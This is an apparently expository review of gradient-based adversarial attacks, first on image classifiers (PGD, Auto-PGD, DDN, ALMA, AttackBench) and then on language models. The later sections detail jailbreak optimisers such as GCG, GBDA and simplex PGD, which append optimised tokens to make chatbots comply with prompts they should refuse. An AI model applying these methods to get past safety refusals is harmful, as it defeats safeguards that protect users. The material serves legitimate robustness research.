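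The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection. It finds the perturbation within the budget that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. Every point between two allowed perturbations is also allowed, so the attack stays within the budget. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared PGD with three versions of this method on three types of model and two datasets. The plainest version lowered accuracy the most in every case. But the study didn't include Auto-PGD, so it doesn't show that Frank–Wolfe beats the strongest projection methods.

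### How the loss can fail

Any of these attacks can fail if the loss gives it no usable gradient. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the image is:

$$\nabla L=-(1-p_y)\nabla Z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla Z_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, then $1-p_y$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient.

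Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 logits. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.12, and the gradient is 0.12 times the difference between the two logits' gradients. Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the lead 20 and the probability about $2\times10^{-9}$. Multiplying them by 100 instead makes the lead 200 and the probability about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Neither change affects which class the network picks for any image. Taking the sign of the gradient lets the attack work when the gradient is tiny, but not when it is exactly zero.

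Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10. A 100-step PGD attack had little effect on it because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, trains a network with its logits divided by a constant and then removes the divisor, which leaves the logits very large. It had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image by attacking the logits directly.

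Their logit difference, in the form $\max_{i\neq y}Z_i-Z_y$ for an attacker who maximises the loss, is positive when the network is wrong. Its gradient doesn't fade as the network becomes more certain, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}Z_i-Z_y}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator of the DLR is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are (5, 3, 1) and the first class is correct, the logit difference is −2 and the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the difference to −20 but leaves the DLR at −0.5.

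Croce and Hein tested the three losses on 43 networks trained for robustness under L-infinity. The table shows the networks' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The PGD column shows the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of a quarter of the budget.

| Loss | PGD with a fixed step | Auto-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
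| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to a loss that uses logits lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by only 1 to 2. The two logit losses, the logit difference and DLR, performed similarly on average, but on individual networks the logit difference was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. The choice of loss made little difference on networks trained for L2.

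### Separate control of direction and norm

Rony and colleagues designed a minimum-norm attack for L2 that needs no penalty weight. They named it Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN, because it uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and sets its length by a separate rule:

$$\delta_k=\varepsilon_k\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2},\quad v=\delta_{k-1}+\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \varepsilon_k=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1}&\text{if the last image fooled the network}\\(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1}&\text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

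In the experiments, the length started at 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.05. If three images in a row fool the network, the length falls to 0.95, 0.90 and then 0.86. If the next one fails, the length rises to 0.90. After 100 successes in a row, the length would be about 0.006, close to the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. Near the boundary between classes, successes and failures alternate. Each success and failure together multiply the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the attack keeps refining its answer.

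DDN is much faster than Carlini and Wagner's attack. On the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 100 iterations of DDN took less than 10 minutes, while the older attack took 35 hours. DDN succeeded on 99.6% of the pictures, and its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.38, compared with 0.47 for the older attack. On MNIST, however, Carlini and Wagner's attack found slightly smaller perturbations, even when DDN ran for 1,000 iterations.

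The difference is largest when computation is limited. Rony and colleagues gave DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack 100 iterations each to push MNIST digits towards the hardest wrong class. DDN always succeeded, while Carlini and Wagner's attack with a single weight succeeded 31.7% of the time. A later attack, fast minimum-norm (FMN), extends DDN's approach to other norms.

### Weights that change during the attack

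Another way to avoid restarting for every penalty weight is to update the weight and the perturbation together. Optimisation researchers have long done this with augmented Lagrangian methods, which Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, adapted to image classifiers. Their attack, ALMA, minimises a distance $D$ plus a penalty $P$:

$$D(x+\delta,x)+P(h,\rho,\mu),\qquad P=\begin{cases}\mu h+\mu\rho h^2+\tfrac16\rho^2h^3&\text{if }h\ge0\\[2pt]\dfrac{\mu h}{1-\rho h}&\text{if }h<0\end{cases}$$

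Here $h$ is the DLR with its sign reversed, so it is negative when the attack has succeeded. The penalty weight is $\mu$, and $\rho$ controls how steeply the penalty rises. At each iteration, ALMA computes a new weight from the slope of $P$ at the current $h$. If $\mu$ and $\rho$ are both 1, the new weight is 2.125 when the attack is failing with $h=0.5$ and 0.44 when it is succeeding with $h=-0.5$. The lower weight makes shortening the perturbation more important.

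In practice, the weight fluctuated too much, so the 1,000-iteration version of ALMA combines 90% of the old weight with 10% of the new one. For one MNIST digit, this reduced the length of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also increases $\rho$ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example and made little progress over 10 iterations.

The 2020 paper compared the attacks' median perturbation sizes, averaged over three networks for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, ALMA reached an L2 norm of 0.38 in 1,000 iterations, compared with 0.42 for DDN. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.40 but used 78 times as many passes. On ImageNet, ALMA reached 0.35, DDN 0.50 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 0.57. ALMA can also minimise other differentiable distances because it doesn't rely on the geometry of a particular norm.

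Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, treat the search as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to minimise

$$\lambda_1\|\delta\|+\lambda_2\log\left(1+e^{m}\right),\qquad m=Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i$$

and the other raises $\lambda_2$ while the network still gives the correct answer and lowers it once the answer is wrong. The two weights always add up to 1. This is a primal-dual method, and the plain version, PDGD, takes one forward and one backward pass per iteration, like PGD.

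PDGD suits L2, but ordinary gradient steps handle the L-infinity norm poorly because its gradient usually involves only the largest entry of the perturbation. A second version, PDPGD, takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then reduces the norm with a proximal operator, which finds the best compromise between a small norm and staying close to the perturbation just computed. For a perturbation of (0.10, 0.03) and a strength of 0.05, the L-infinity operator gives (0.05, 0.03), reducing only the larger entry. The L2 operator gives (0.052, 0.016), shrinking both entries by the same factor.

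### The AttackBench comparison

The papers above used different networks, budgets and settings, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to produce one. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the original authors' code, and ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but the runs it itemises add up to 650. Each attack could use 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Fixed-budget attacks had to use the same allowance to search for the smallest budget that worked.

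AttackBench ranks attacks by an optimality score. For each image, it takes the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found, and treats these results together as the best known attack. It then plots the network's accuracy against the budget, both for this best attack and for the attack under test, and measures the area under each curve:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

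Here $\rho_0$ is the accuracy without an attack, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best known attack reduces accuracy to zero. Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the smallest perturbations known to fool it are 0.20 and 0.40. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.22 and 0.40 has an area of 0.31, compared with 0.30 for the best known attack. Its score is (0.40 − 0.31)/(0.40 − 0.30), or 90%. The final score is the average over all the networks. It doesn't measure whether the perturbed images also fool other networks, and those made by strong iterative attacks often don't.

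The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results from 2024.

| Norm | Attack | Optimality (%) | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9 | 278 |
| L2 | Auto-PGD | 92.9 | 709 |
| L2 | Auto-PGD, targeted | 92.2 | 642 |
| L2 | PDGD | 91.7 | 280 |
| L2 | FMN | 90.8 | 275 |
| L-infinity | Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6 | 626 |
| L-infinity | Auto-PGD | 97.5 | 712 |
| L-infinity | Basic iterative method (repeated sign steps) | 94.6 | 692 |
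| L-infinity | PDPGD | 90.8 | 285 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 62.9 | 8 |

The targeted version of Auto-PGD tries to push the image into several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result, so its overall goal is still untargeted. The one-step method is far weaker but needs very little computation. It still used about 40 forward and 20 backward passes because AttackBench repeated it with different perturbation limits to find the smallest one that worked.

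DDN tied with Auto-PGD under L2 in less than half the time, even though it used more passes (998 forward and 998 backward, compared with 775 and 755). Cinà and colleagues attribute a similar gap under L1 to Auto-PGD's original code and the added search over budgets. On ImageNet under L-infinity, a different implementation of Auto-PGD took 334 seconds, almost the same as FMN. The number of passes is therefore a better guide to how much computation a method needs than the running time of one implementation.

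The 2,000-pass limit also affects the ranking. Most implementations of Carlini and Wagner's attack run 10,000 steps for each of several weights, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the search to fit the limit. The attack's absence from the top five doesn't show how well it does with tens of thousands of passes. DDN also led under L2 on ImageNet, where it had done much worse than ALMA in the 2020 comparison. The two studies used different networks and measures, so neither shows which attack is better in general.

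### Implementation gaps and shared features

In some cases, the choice of implementation mattered more than the choice of attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART started each attack from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

The gaps on ImageNet were almost as large. Under L2, Auto-PGD scored 95.9% in the AdvLib library but 36.2% in the original code, and under L-infinity it scored 97% and 39.1%. AdvLib used the DLR loss by default, whereas the original code used cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues didn't isolate the loss as the cause, but vanishing gradients are a plausible explanation. They also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. When an attack from a standard library fails against a network, the reason may be a poor implementation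 rather than the network's robustness.

Nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the step size doesn't depend on the gradient's original size. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Momentum and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable, appear in only some of the leading attacks. These patterns don't isolate the effect of each feature. Croce and Hein provide more direct evidence for adjusting the step size, because they compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD using the same momentum and loss.

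### Combinations of attacks

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so each missed some smaller perturbations that another found. Running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image should therefore help. Croce and Hein had already done this in 2020 with AutoAttack, which became a standard test for defences. It runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, another gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. They tested more than 50 networks from published papers and found lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two. For 13 networks, the drop was more than 10%.

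*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) restated the AttackBench rankings without new experiments. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues turned Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack that, much like DDN, shrinks its budget after a success and expands it after a failure. They pooled it with six other attacks, including DDN, ALMA and PDGD, and built combinations limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. A program repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack would raise the average optimality score most per extra pass. It chose the combinations using 17 networks, and the group tested them on 13 others.

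Under L2, the largest combination gives 6,100 passes to PDGD, 3,000 to ALMA, 2,900 to the new version of Auto-PGD and none to DDN, the joint leader in 2024. The program selects attacks only for what they add to those already chosen, so DDN isn't necessarily weak on its own. Under L-infinity, Auto-PGD remains the main component with 7,500 passes, followed by PDPGD with 3,500 and FMN with 1,000.

At the usual L2 budgets, the 12,000-pass combination lowered accuracy on the 13 test networks by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, which classified 20.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. The 4,000-pass version also matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks, although AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 passes on some of them.

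Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the usual budgets, by an average of 0.2 points. These methods may have little room left to improve under L-infinity, since tripling the passes from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average optimality score by 0.28 points, compared with 0.73 under L2. But the score only measures the distance to the best result from the same pool, and every attack in that pool follows gradients. If a defence masks its gradients, these attacks could all miss the same adversarial examples, so AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

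## How is the problem solved for text?

An attacker with a language model's weights can compute exact gradients, as with an image classifier. But the attacker can't simply follow them, because a small step away from one token almost never ends at another. Attackers have two main ways around this. Substitution methods use the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then test them on the model. Relaxation methods replace each token with a weighted mix of all the tokens in the vocabulary, adjust the mix by gradient descent and convert the result back into tokens.

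### Why gradient steps fail on tokens

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and the attacker may change one token. The attacker wants to lower the loss, which is $(x+0.5)^2+(y-1)^2$ when that token's embedding is $(x, y)$. The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1.25. The vocabulary has three other tokens, at (0, 3), (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1).

The gradient at the current token is (1, −2), so a descent step of size 0.1 leads to (−0.1, 0.2), where the loss is only 0.80. The model could process that vector, but the attacker can't type it because no token has that embedding. The nearest token is still the current one, at (0, 0), so an attacker who rounds to the nearest token after every small step never moves.

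Rounding only at the end works better here. Gradient descent would reach the minimum at (−0.5, 1), whose nearest token, at (−0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.25. But real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and the attacker has to round many embeddings at once. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, tested an attack that optimises the embeddings freely and then rounds each to the closest token. On each of the five victim models, it had the lowest success rate of four attacks, between 6% and 30%.

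The attacker also cannot try every possible text. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $L$ positions, there are $V^L$ candidates, which is about $10^{96}$ for a vocabulary of 65,000 and 20 positions. Even changing only one token of the current text gives about 1.3 million candidates, and testing each takes a forward pass.

### Swaps guided by the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to compare swaps instead of taking a step along it. Their main victim was a news classifier that reads text character by character, so its tokens were single characters. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the one-hot vector at that position by −1 in entry $a$ and +1 in entry $b$. A linear approximation of the change in loss is therefore:

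$$L_{a\to b}-L\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_b}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a}=(e_b-e_a)\cdot g$$

Here $z$ is the one-hot vector, $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two tokens' embeddings, and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every swap at every position. HotFlip picks the swap with the highest estimate, because the goal is to raise the classifier's loss.

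To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partly altered texts and extends each by one more change. It scores a sequence of changes by adding up the estimated changes in loss, and computes a new gradient after each change. With 10 texts in the beam and 20 changes, this takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. For an article of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, computing the exact loss after every possible change in the same search would take 2.8 million forward passes.

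HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. An insertion pushes the rest of the word to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a series of swaps, one at each position that changes. It divides the total estimated increase in loss by the length of the combined change, so that long shifts aren't favoured merely because they alter more positions.

On news articles, the attacker could change up to 10% of the characters. The beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one article, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the label from world news to science and technology.

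The method worked much less well on whole words, because Ebrahimi's group excluded function words and required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the word it replaced. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### When the best-ranked swap makes things worse

The linear estimate is cheap, but it can be badly wrong. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient at the current token is (1, −2), which gives these estimates for the three possible swaps:

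| New token | Estimated change in loss | True change | True loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 3) | −6 | +3 | 4.25 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | +1 | 2.25 |

The swap with the best estimate is the worst of the three. Its estimate implies a loss of −4.75, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The loss does fall as $y$ starts to rise, as the gradient indicates, but the token at (0, 3) lies far beyond the minimum at $y=1$. For this loss, the error of the estimate equals the squared distance between the original token and its replacement, which is 9, 0.5 and 2 for the three swaps. An attacker who picked the top-ranked swap would more than triple the loss, but could find the best swap by computing the exact loss of the top two candidates.

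Several groups have met this problem in practice. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make language models malfunction, attributes the errors to tokens far from the current one. It adds that HotFlip tries only one candidate per iteration, while a later method, AutoPrompt, tries several. *GlitchMiner* attributes AutoPrompt's better predictions partly to using gradients with respect to embeddings instead of one-hot vectors. But the formula above shows that both gradients rank the candidates identically, so the advantage must come from testing more of them.

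The attack in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) computes the exact loss for the 50 best-ranked tokens at each position. The same method was still in use in August 2026. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack on chatbots that look up documents, ranks tokens by the linear estimate, discards those that make the text read least naturally, and computes the exact loss only for the rest.

The attacker can also improve the estimate itself. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, which averages the gradients at several random tokens. In the example, the gradients at the three candidates are (1, 4), (0, −1) and (3, 0), and their average is about (1.33, 1). Multiplying each candidate's embedding by this average gives 3 for (0, 3), −0.17 for (−0.5, 0.5) and 2.33 for (1, 1), which ranks the candidates correctly.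 Random tokens from a real vocabulary won't always work so well, so ARCA still computes the exact objective for its best-ranked candidates. Even so, Jones and colleagues found that averaging worked better than using the gradient at the current token alone.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues combined a shortlist with exact evaluation in Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), now the standard attack of this kind on language models. Suppose the attacker wants a model to answer "bananas are blue" and may add 20 tokens to the end of the prompt. Each iteration has five steps:

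1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, list the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Draw $B$ swaps at random from these lists, each of which changes one token.
4. Run the model forward on each of the $B$ altered prompts and compute the exact loss.
5. Keep the altered prompt with the lowest loss.

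Biswas and colleagues used $k=256$ and $B=512$. The 20 lists then contain 5,120 swaps, and each iteration tests about a tenth of them, so the best swap on the lists has only about a 10% chance of being tested. The loss can also rise, because the algorithm replaces the current prompt even if every tested swap would increase it.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in that it tests swaps at all positions in each iteration, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there. If that position has no good swap, AutoPrompt wastes the iteration, but GCG can use a better position. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of forward passes per iteration and tried to make Vicuna, an open chatbot, produce each of 100 target strings exactly. GCG succeeded on 88% of them and AutoPrompt on 25%.

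GCG still changes only one token at a time, so it can get stuck when only a combination of two swaps would lower the loss. It also requires a lot of computation. By the usual estimate, a backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so an iteration with 512 candidates takes as much as 515 forward passes, of which the gradient accounts for three, or 0.6%.

### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

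In May 2026, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, removed the backward pass from GCG. A forward pass already produces hidden states, which are vectors that the model computes between its input and output. The group trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the hidden states of one layer:

$$\hat g=Ah+b$$

Here $h$ denotes the hidden states, and the group fitted $A$ and $b$ by ridge regression, a standard method for linear formulas. To get training data, they ran ordinary GCG for 25 iterations on each of 80 prompts and recorded the starting text and the text after each iteration. They then added seven copies of each text, each with one token changed at random, which gave 16,640 examples. The predicted gradient is used only to choose the shortlists, and GCG still picks the swap by its exact loss.

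The group tested GCG with both kinds of gradient on two sets of prompts that chatbots should refuse. The table shows the results on the larger set, which has 320 test prompts.

| Victim model | Success, exact gradient | Success, predicted gradient | Success, random tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |

On a third model, Qwen3-4B, both versions succeeded about 5% of the time. All the differences between exact and predicted gradients were within the margin of error. The predicted version processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second and, where the attacks worked at all, produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second.

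This speed-up is larger than expected, because removing the backward pass saves less than 1% of the computation if an iteration tests 512 candidates. Ciosek and colleagues used the default number of candidates in the GCG software, so the gain may depend on how that software and the hardware handle backward passes.

Predicted gradients do much worse without an exact check. Ciosek's group also attacked the embeddings directly, using the fast gradient sign method and PGD. On Qwen3-4B, predicted gradients gave the one-step attack 532% more successes per second but lowered its success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%. With ten steps, the success rate fell from 35.6% to 3.9%, probably because the prediction errors accumulated. The predictor also needs retraining for each new use. In one of the embedding experiments, training took so long that the method saved time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks, depending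 on the data.

### Weights over tokens

A continuous relaxation lets each position hold a mixture of tokens. The attacker assigns the tokens in the vocabulary non-negative weights that sum to 1, and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. The possible weight vectors form a simplex, whose corners are the one-hot vectors, each representing a single token. The weights can change smoothly within the simplex, so the attacker can use gradient descent.

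A mixture of tokens may work when no single token does. In the two-dimensional example, a mixture of 80% (−0.5, 0.5) and 20% (0, 3) lies at (−0.4, 1), where the loss is 0.01. Rounding to the token with the most weight raises the loss to 0.25, which is still the lowest loss of any single token. Another mixture, with two-thirds of the weight on (0, 0) and a third on (0, 3), lies at (0, 1) and also has a loss of 0.25. Rounding this one gives the original token, (0, 0), which has a loss of 1.25.

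Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, dealt with this by optimising a probability distribution over texts. Their attack, GBDA, stores a number $\Theta_{ij}$ for each position $i$ and token $j$, and draws mixtures with the Gumbel-softmax formula:

$$\tilde\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij}+n_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_v\exp\left((\Theta_{iv}+n_{iv})/T\right)}$$

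The random noise $n_{ij}$ changes which token gets the most weight, and the temperature $T$ controls how much of the weight it gets. If the values of $\Theta_{ij}+n_{ij}$ for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the largest weight is 0.67 at $T=1$ and 0.99995 at $T=0.1$, so each mixture is close to a single real token at low temperatures. GBDA starts with most of the weight on the original text and updates $\Theta$ for 100 iterations. It then samples at most 100 real texts and stops at the first that fools the model.

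GBDA also makes it easy to add penalties, as in the image attacks that minimise a weighted sum. Guo and colleagues penalised texts to which a language model assigned low probability and texts whose meaning differed from the original's by an automatic measure. GBDA lowered the accuracy of one news classifier, based on the language model BERT, from 95.1% to 2.5% and took about 20 seconds per text. It can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them.

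GBDA did far worse at forcing language models to produce a given text, and in the test by Zou and colleagues it never produced an exact target string. A classifier has only a few labels, so changing a few words can be enough to change its output, whereas a target string requires the model to choose each token from the whole vocabulary. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that the mixtures GBDA draws are concentrated on a few tokens, but the underlying distribution need not be, so the final text may differ greatly from the mixtures that worked.

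### Projected gradient descent on the simplex

Geisler's group adapted PGD, the standard image attack, to optimise the weights directly. After each gradient step, the attack projects the weights at each position back onto the simplex. The projection subtracts the same number from every weight and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the remaining weights add up to 1.

Suppose the weights for three tokens are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a gradient step changes them to (0.9, 0.4, −0.1). The projection subtracts 0.15 from each weight, giving (0.75, 0.25, −0.25), then sets the negative weight to zero, giving (0.75, 0.25, 0). It often removes tokens this way. On one prompt, it reduced the possible tokens at each position from about 65,000 to 10. That still leaves $10^{20}$ combinations for 20 positions, but gradient descent gives the attacker a preferred token at each position.

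An entropy projection then concentrates the weights further. It measures their spread with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights and is zero when one token has all the weight. For (0.75, 0.25, 0), the index is 0.375. To reach a target of 0.18, the projection moves the weights away from the even split (0.5, 0.5, 0) until they are (0.9, 0.1, 0). The paper's pseudocode reverses the comparison between the index and the target, so read literally, it would leave these weights unchanged and spread out weights that were already more concentrated than the target.

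After every iteration, the attack forms a text from the token with the most weight at each position, computes the exact loss of that text and keeps the best text so far. It can also vary the number of tokens by giving each position a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model can attend to it, where 0 removes the token.

The entropy projection and variable length matter less than the choice of relaxation. Without either, the average loss was 0.092. Allowing the length to vary reduced it to 0.085, and adding the entropy projection reduced it to 0.078. The standard errors were 0.009 to 0.014, so the benefit of each is uncertain.

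PGD's main advantage over GCG is speed. On Vicuna, it ran 28.2 iterations per second, compared with 0.3 for GCG, which had to test 256 candidates per iteration. After 60 seconds per prompt, PGD had succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. Geisler and colleagues ran PGD on 25 prompts at once and divided the time among them. They also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which can greatly overstate how often an attack works. They report that PGD reached the same loss as GCG with as little as a tenth of the computation.

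### Exponentiated gradient descent

Biswas and colleagues avoid the subtraction by multiplying the weights instead. If $w_j$ is a token's weight, $g_j$ its gradient entry and $\eta$ the step size, the update is:

$$w_j\leftarrow\frac{w_j\,e^{-\eta g_j}}{\sum_v w_v\,e^{-\eta g_v}}$$

The exponential is positive and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1, so the result is always on the simplex. Dividing by the total is itself a projection, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, as the distance.

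The table applies both methods to the weights from the earlier example, with the same gradient and step size.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Step size times negative gradient | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| After projected gradient descent | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After exponentiated gradient descent | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Projected gradient descent eliminates the third token, while exponentiated gradient descent only reduces its weight, because a multiplicative update never makes a weight exactly zero. Biswas and colleagues therefore add a penalty to concentrate the weights on one token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, which is zero only when a single token has all the weight. They also add an entropy term, which by itself would spread the weights out. With both terms, the largest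 weights rose markedly during the attack.

The group proved that the basic method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, provided the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small. The proof doesn't cover models with activation functions with sharp corners, such as the common ReLU, or the version of the method the group tested, which uses the Adam optimiser. Even where the proof applies, it concerns the mixtures and doesn't guarantee that the rounded text will have a low loss.

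In the experiments, each attack ran for the same number of iterations on 200 prompts that chatbots should refuse. Two other models judged whether the answers complied.

| Victim model | GCG | Projected gradient descent | Exponentiated gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% |
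| MPT | 43.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% |

Exponentiated gradient descent did best on every model, although it led the runner-up on Vicuna by only four prompts. It also beat GCG, even though each GCG iteration used hundreds of forward passes. The comparison with projected gradient descent is less certain because Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version, as Geisler's code wasn't public. AttackBench showed that, on images, two implementations of the same attack can score very differently.

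### Turning tokens back into text

An attack can succeed on a sequence of tokens and fail once the attacker types it as text. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits a given string the same way, and the resulting tokens may differ from those in the attack. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that produced the tokens "jui" and "cy". Together they spell "juicy", but the tokeniser splits that word into "juic" and "y", so the model receives different tokens.

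About 2% of GBDA's tokens changed in this way, and most of its adversarial examples still worked. Longer texts are more likely to be affected. If each token had an independent 2% chance of changing, about a third of 20-token strings would contain at least one changed token. Guo and colleagues suggest drawing new texts until one survives the conversion, and they calculated all their reported accuracies after this step.

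### Text optimisers with equal computation

The studies above gave attacks equal numbers of iterations or equal time, but an iteration of GCG takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as one of PGD. *Claudini* instead gave each attack $10^{17}$ FLOPs per run. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is enough for about 286,000 forward passes on 25 tokens, or roughly 550 GCG iterations with 512 candidates each.

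The task was to find a 15-token prompt that makes a model produce a given sequence of 10 random tokens. Random targets have no meaning that an attack could exploit, so the task isolates how well each method optimises. The researchers collected 33 earlier methods and removed parts designed to get round refusals, such as extra weight on the first word of the answer. A method that depends on those parts may do better in its intended use than in this test.

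The table shows the average loss on new targets for some of the methods.

| Method | Type | Five models | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-GCG with LSGM | Substitution | 3.23 | 4.05 | 3.41 |
| GCG | Substitution | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 |
| PGD | Relaxation | 4.44 | 7.12 | 3.54 |
| ARCA | Substitution | 7.11 | 12.26 | 9.51 |
| AutoPrompt | Substitution | 9.24 | 11.67 | 7.55 |
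| GBDA | Relaxation | 11.01 | 11.17 | 12.15 |
| I-GCG, tuned | Substitution | 2.51 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Version 82, designed by AI agents | Relaxation | 1.85 | 0.27 | 4.49 |

The paper defines the loss as a sum over the ten target tokens, but the values are too small to be sums and appear to be averages per token. Guessing uniformly among Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.9 per token, and the weakest methods did no better. A loss of 4 means the model gave each target token a probability of about 2% on average, so even the best earlier methods, with their default settings, were far from making Qwen produce the whole sequence.

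GCG and its descendants took the top eight places among the untuned methods. The leader, I-GCG with LSGM, rescales the gradient as it passes through certain layers of the model. PGD came ninth, almost level with GCG, so the tenfold efficiency gain that Geisler and colleagues measured didn't reappear when both methods used the same amount of arithmetic. The gap between GCG and AutoPrompt was still present. The methods that use no gradients all finished in the bottom twelve.

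The researchers then asked AI agents, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, to design better optimisers. The agents could read the code and results of the earlier methods, write a new method, test it and try again. They ran 100 experiments, first on Qwen, then on Llama-2 and Gemma. For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, to tune each of 25 earlier methods in 100 trials on Qwen. The best tuned method reached a loss of 1.41 on the Qwen targets used for development, while the agents' version 82 reached 0.12.

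That advantage was largely specific to Qwen. On new Qwen targets, version 82's loss was still about an eighth of tuned I-GCG's, but averaged over five models it was only 26% lower. On Llama-2, which the agents had also used for development, 12 of the earlier methods with their default settings beat version 82.

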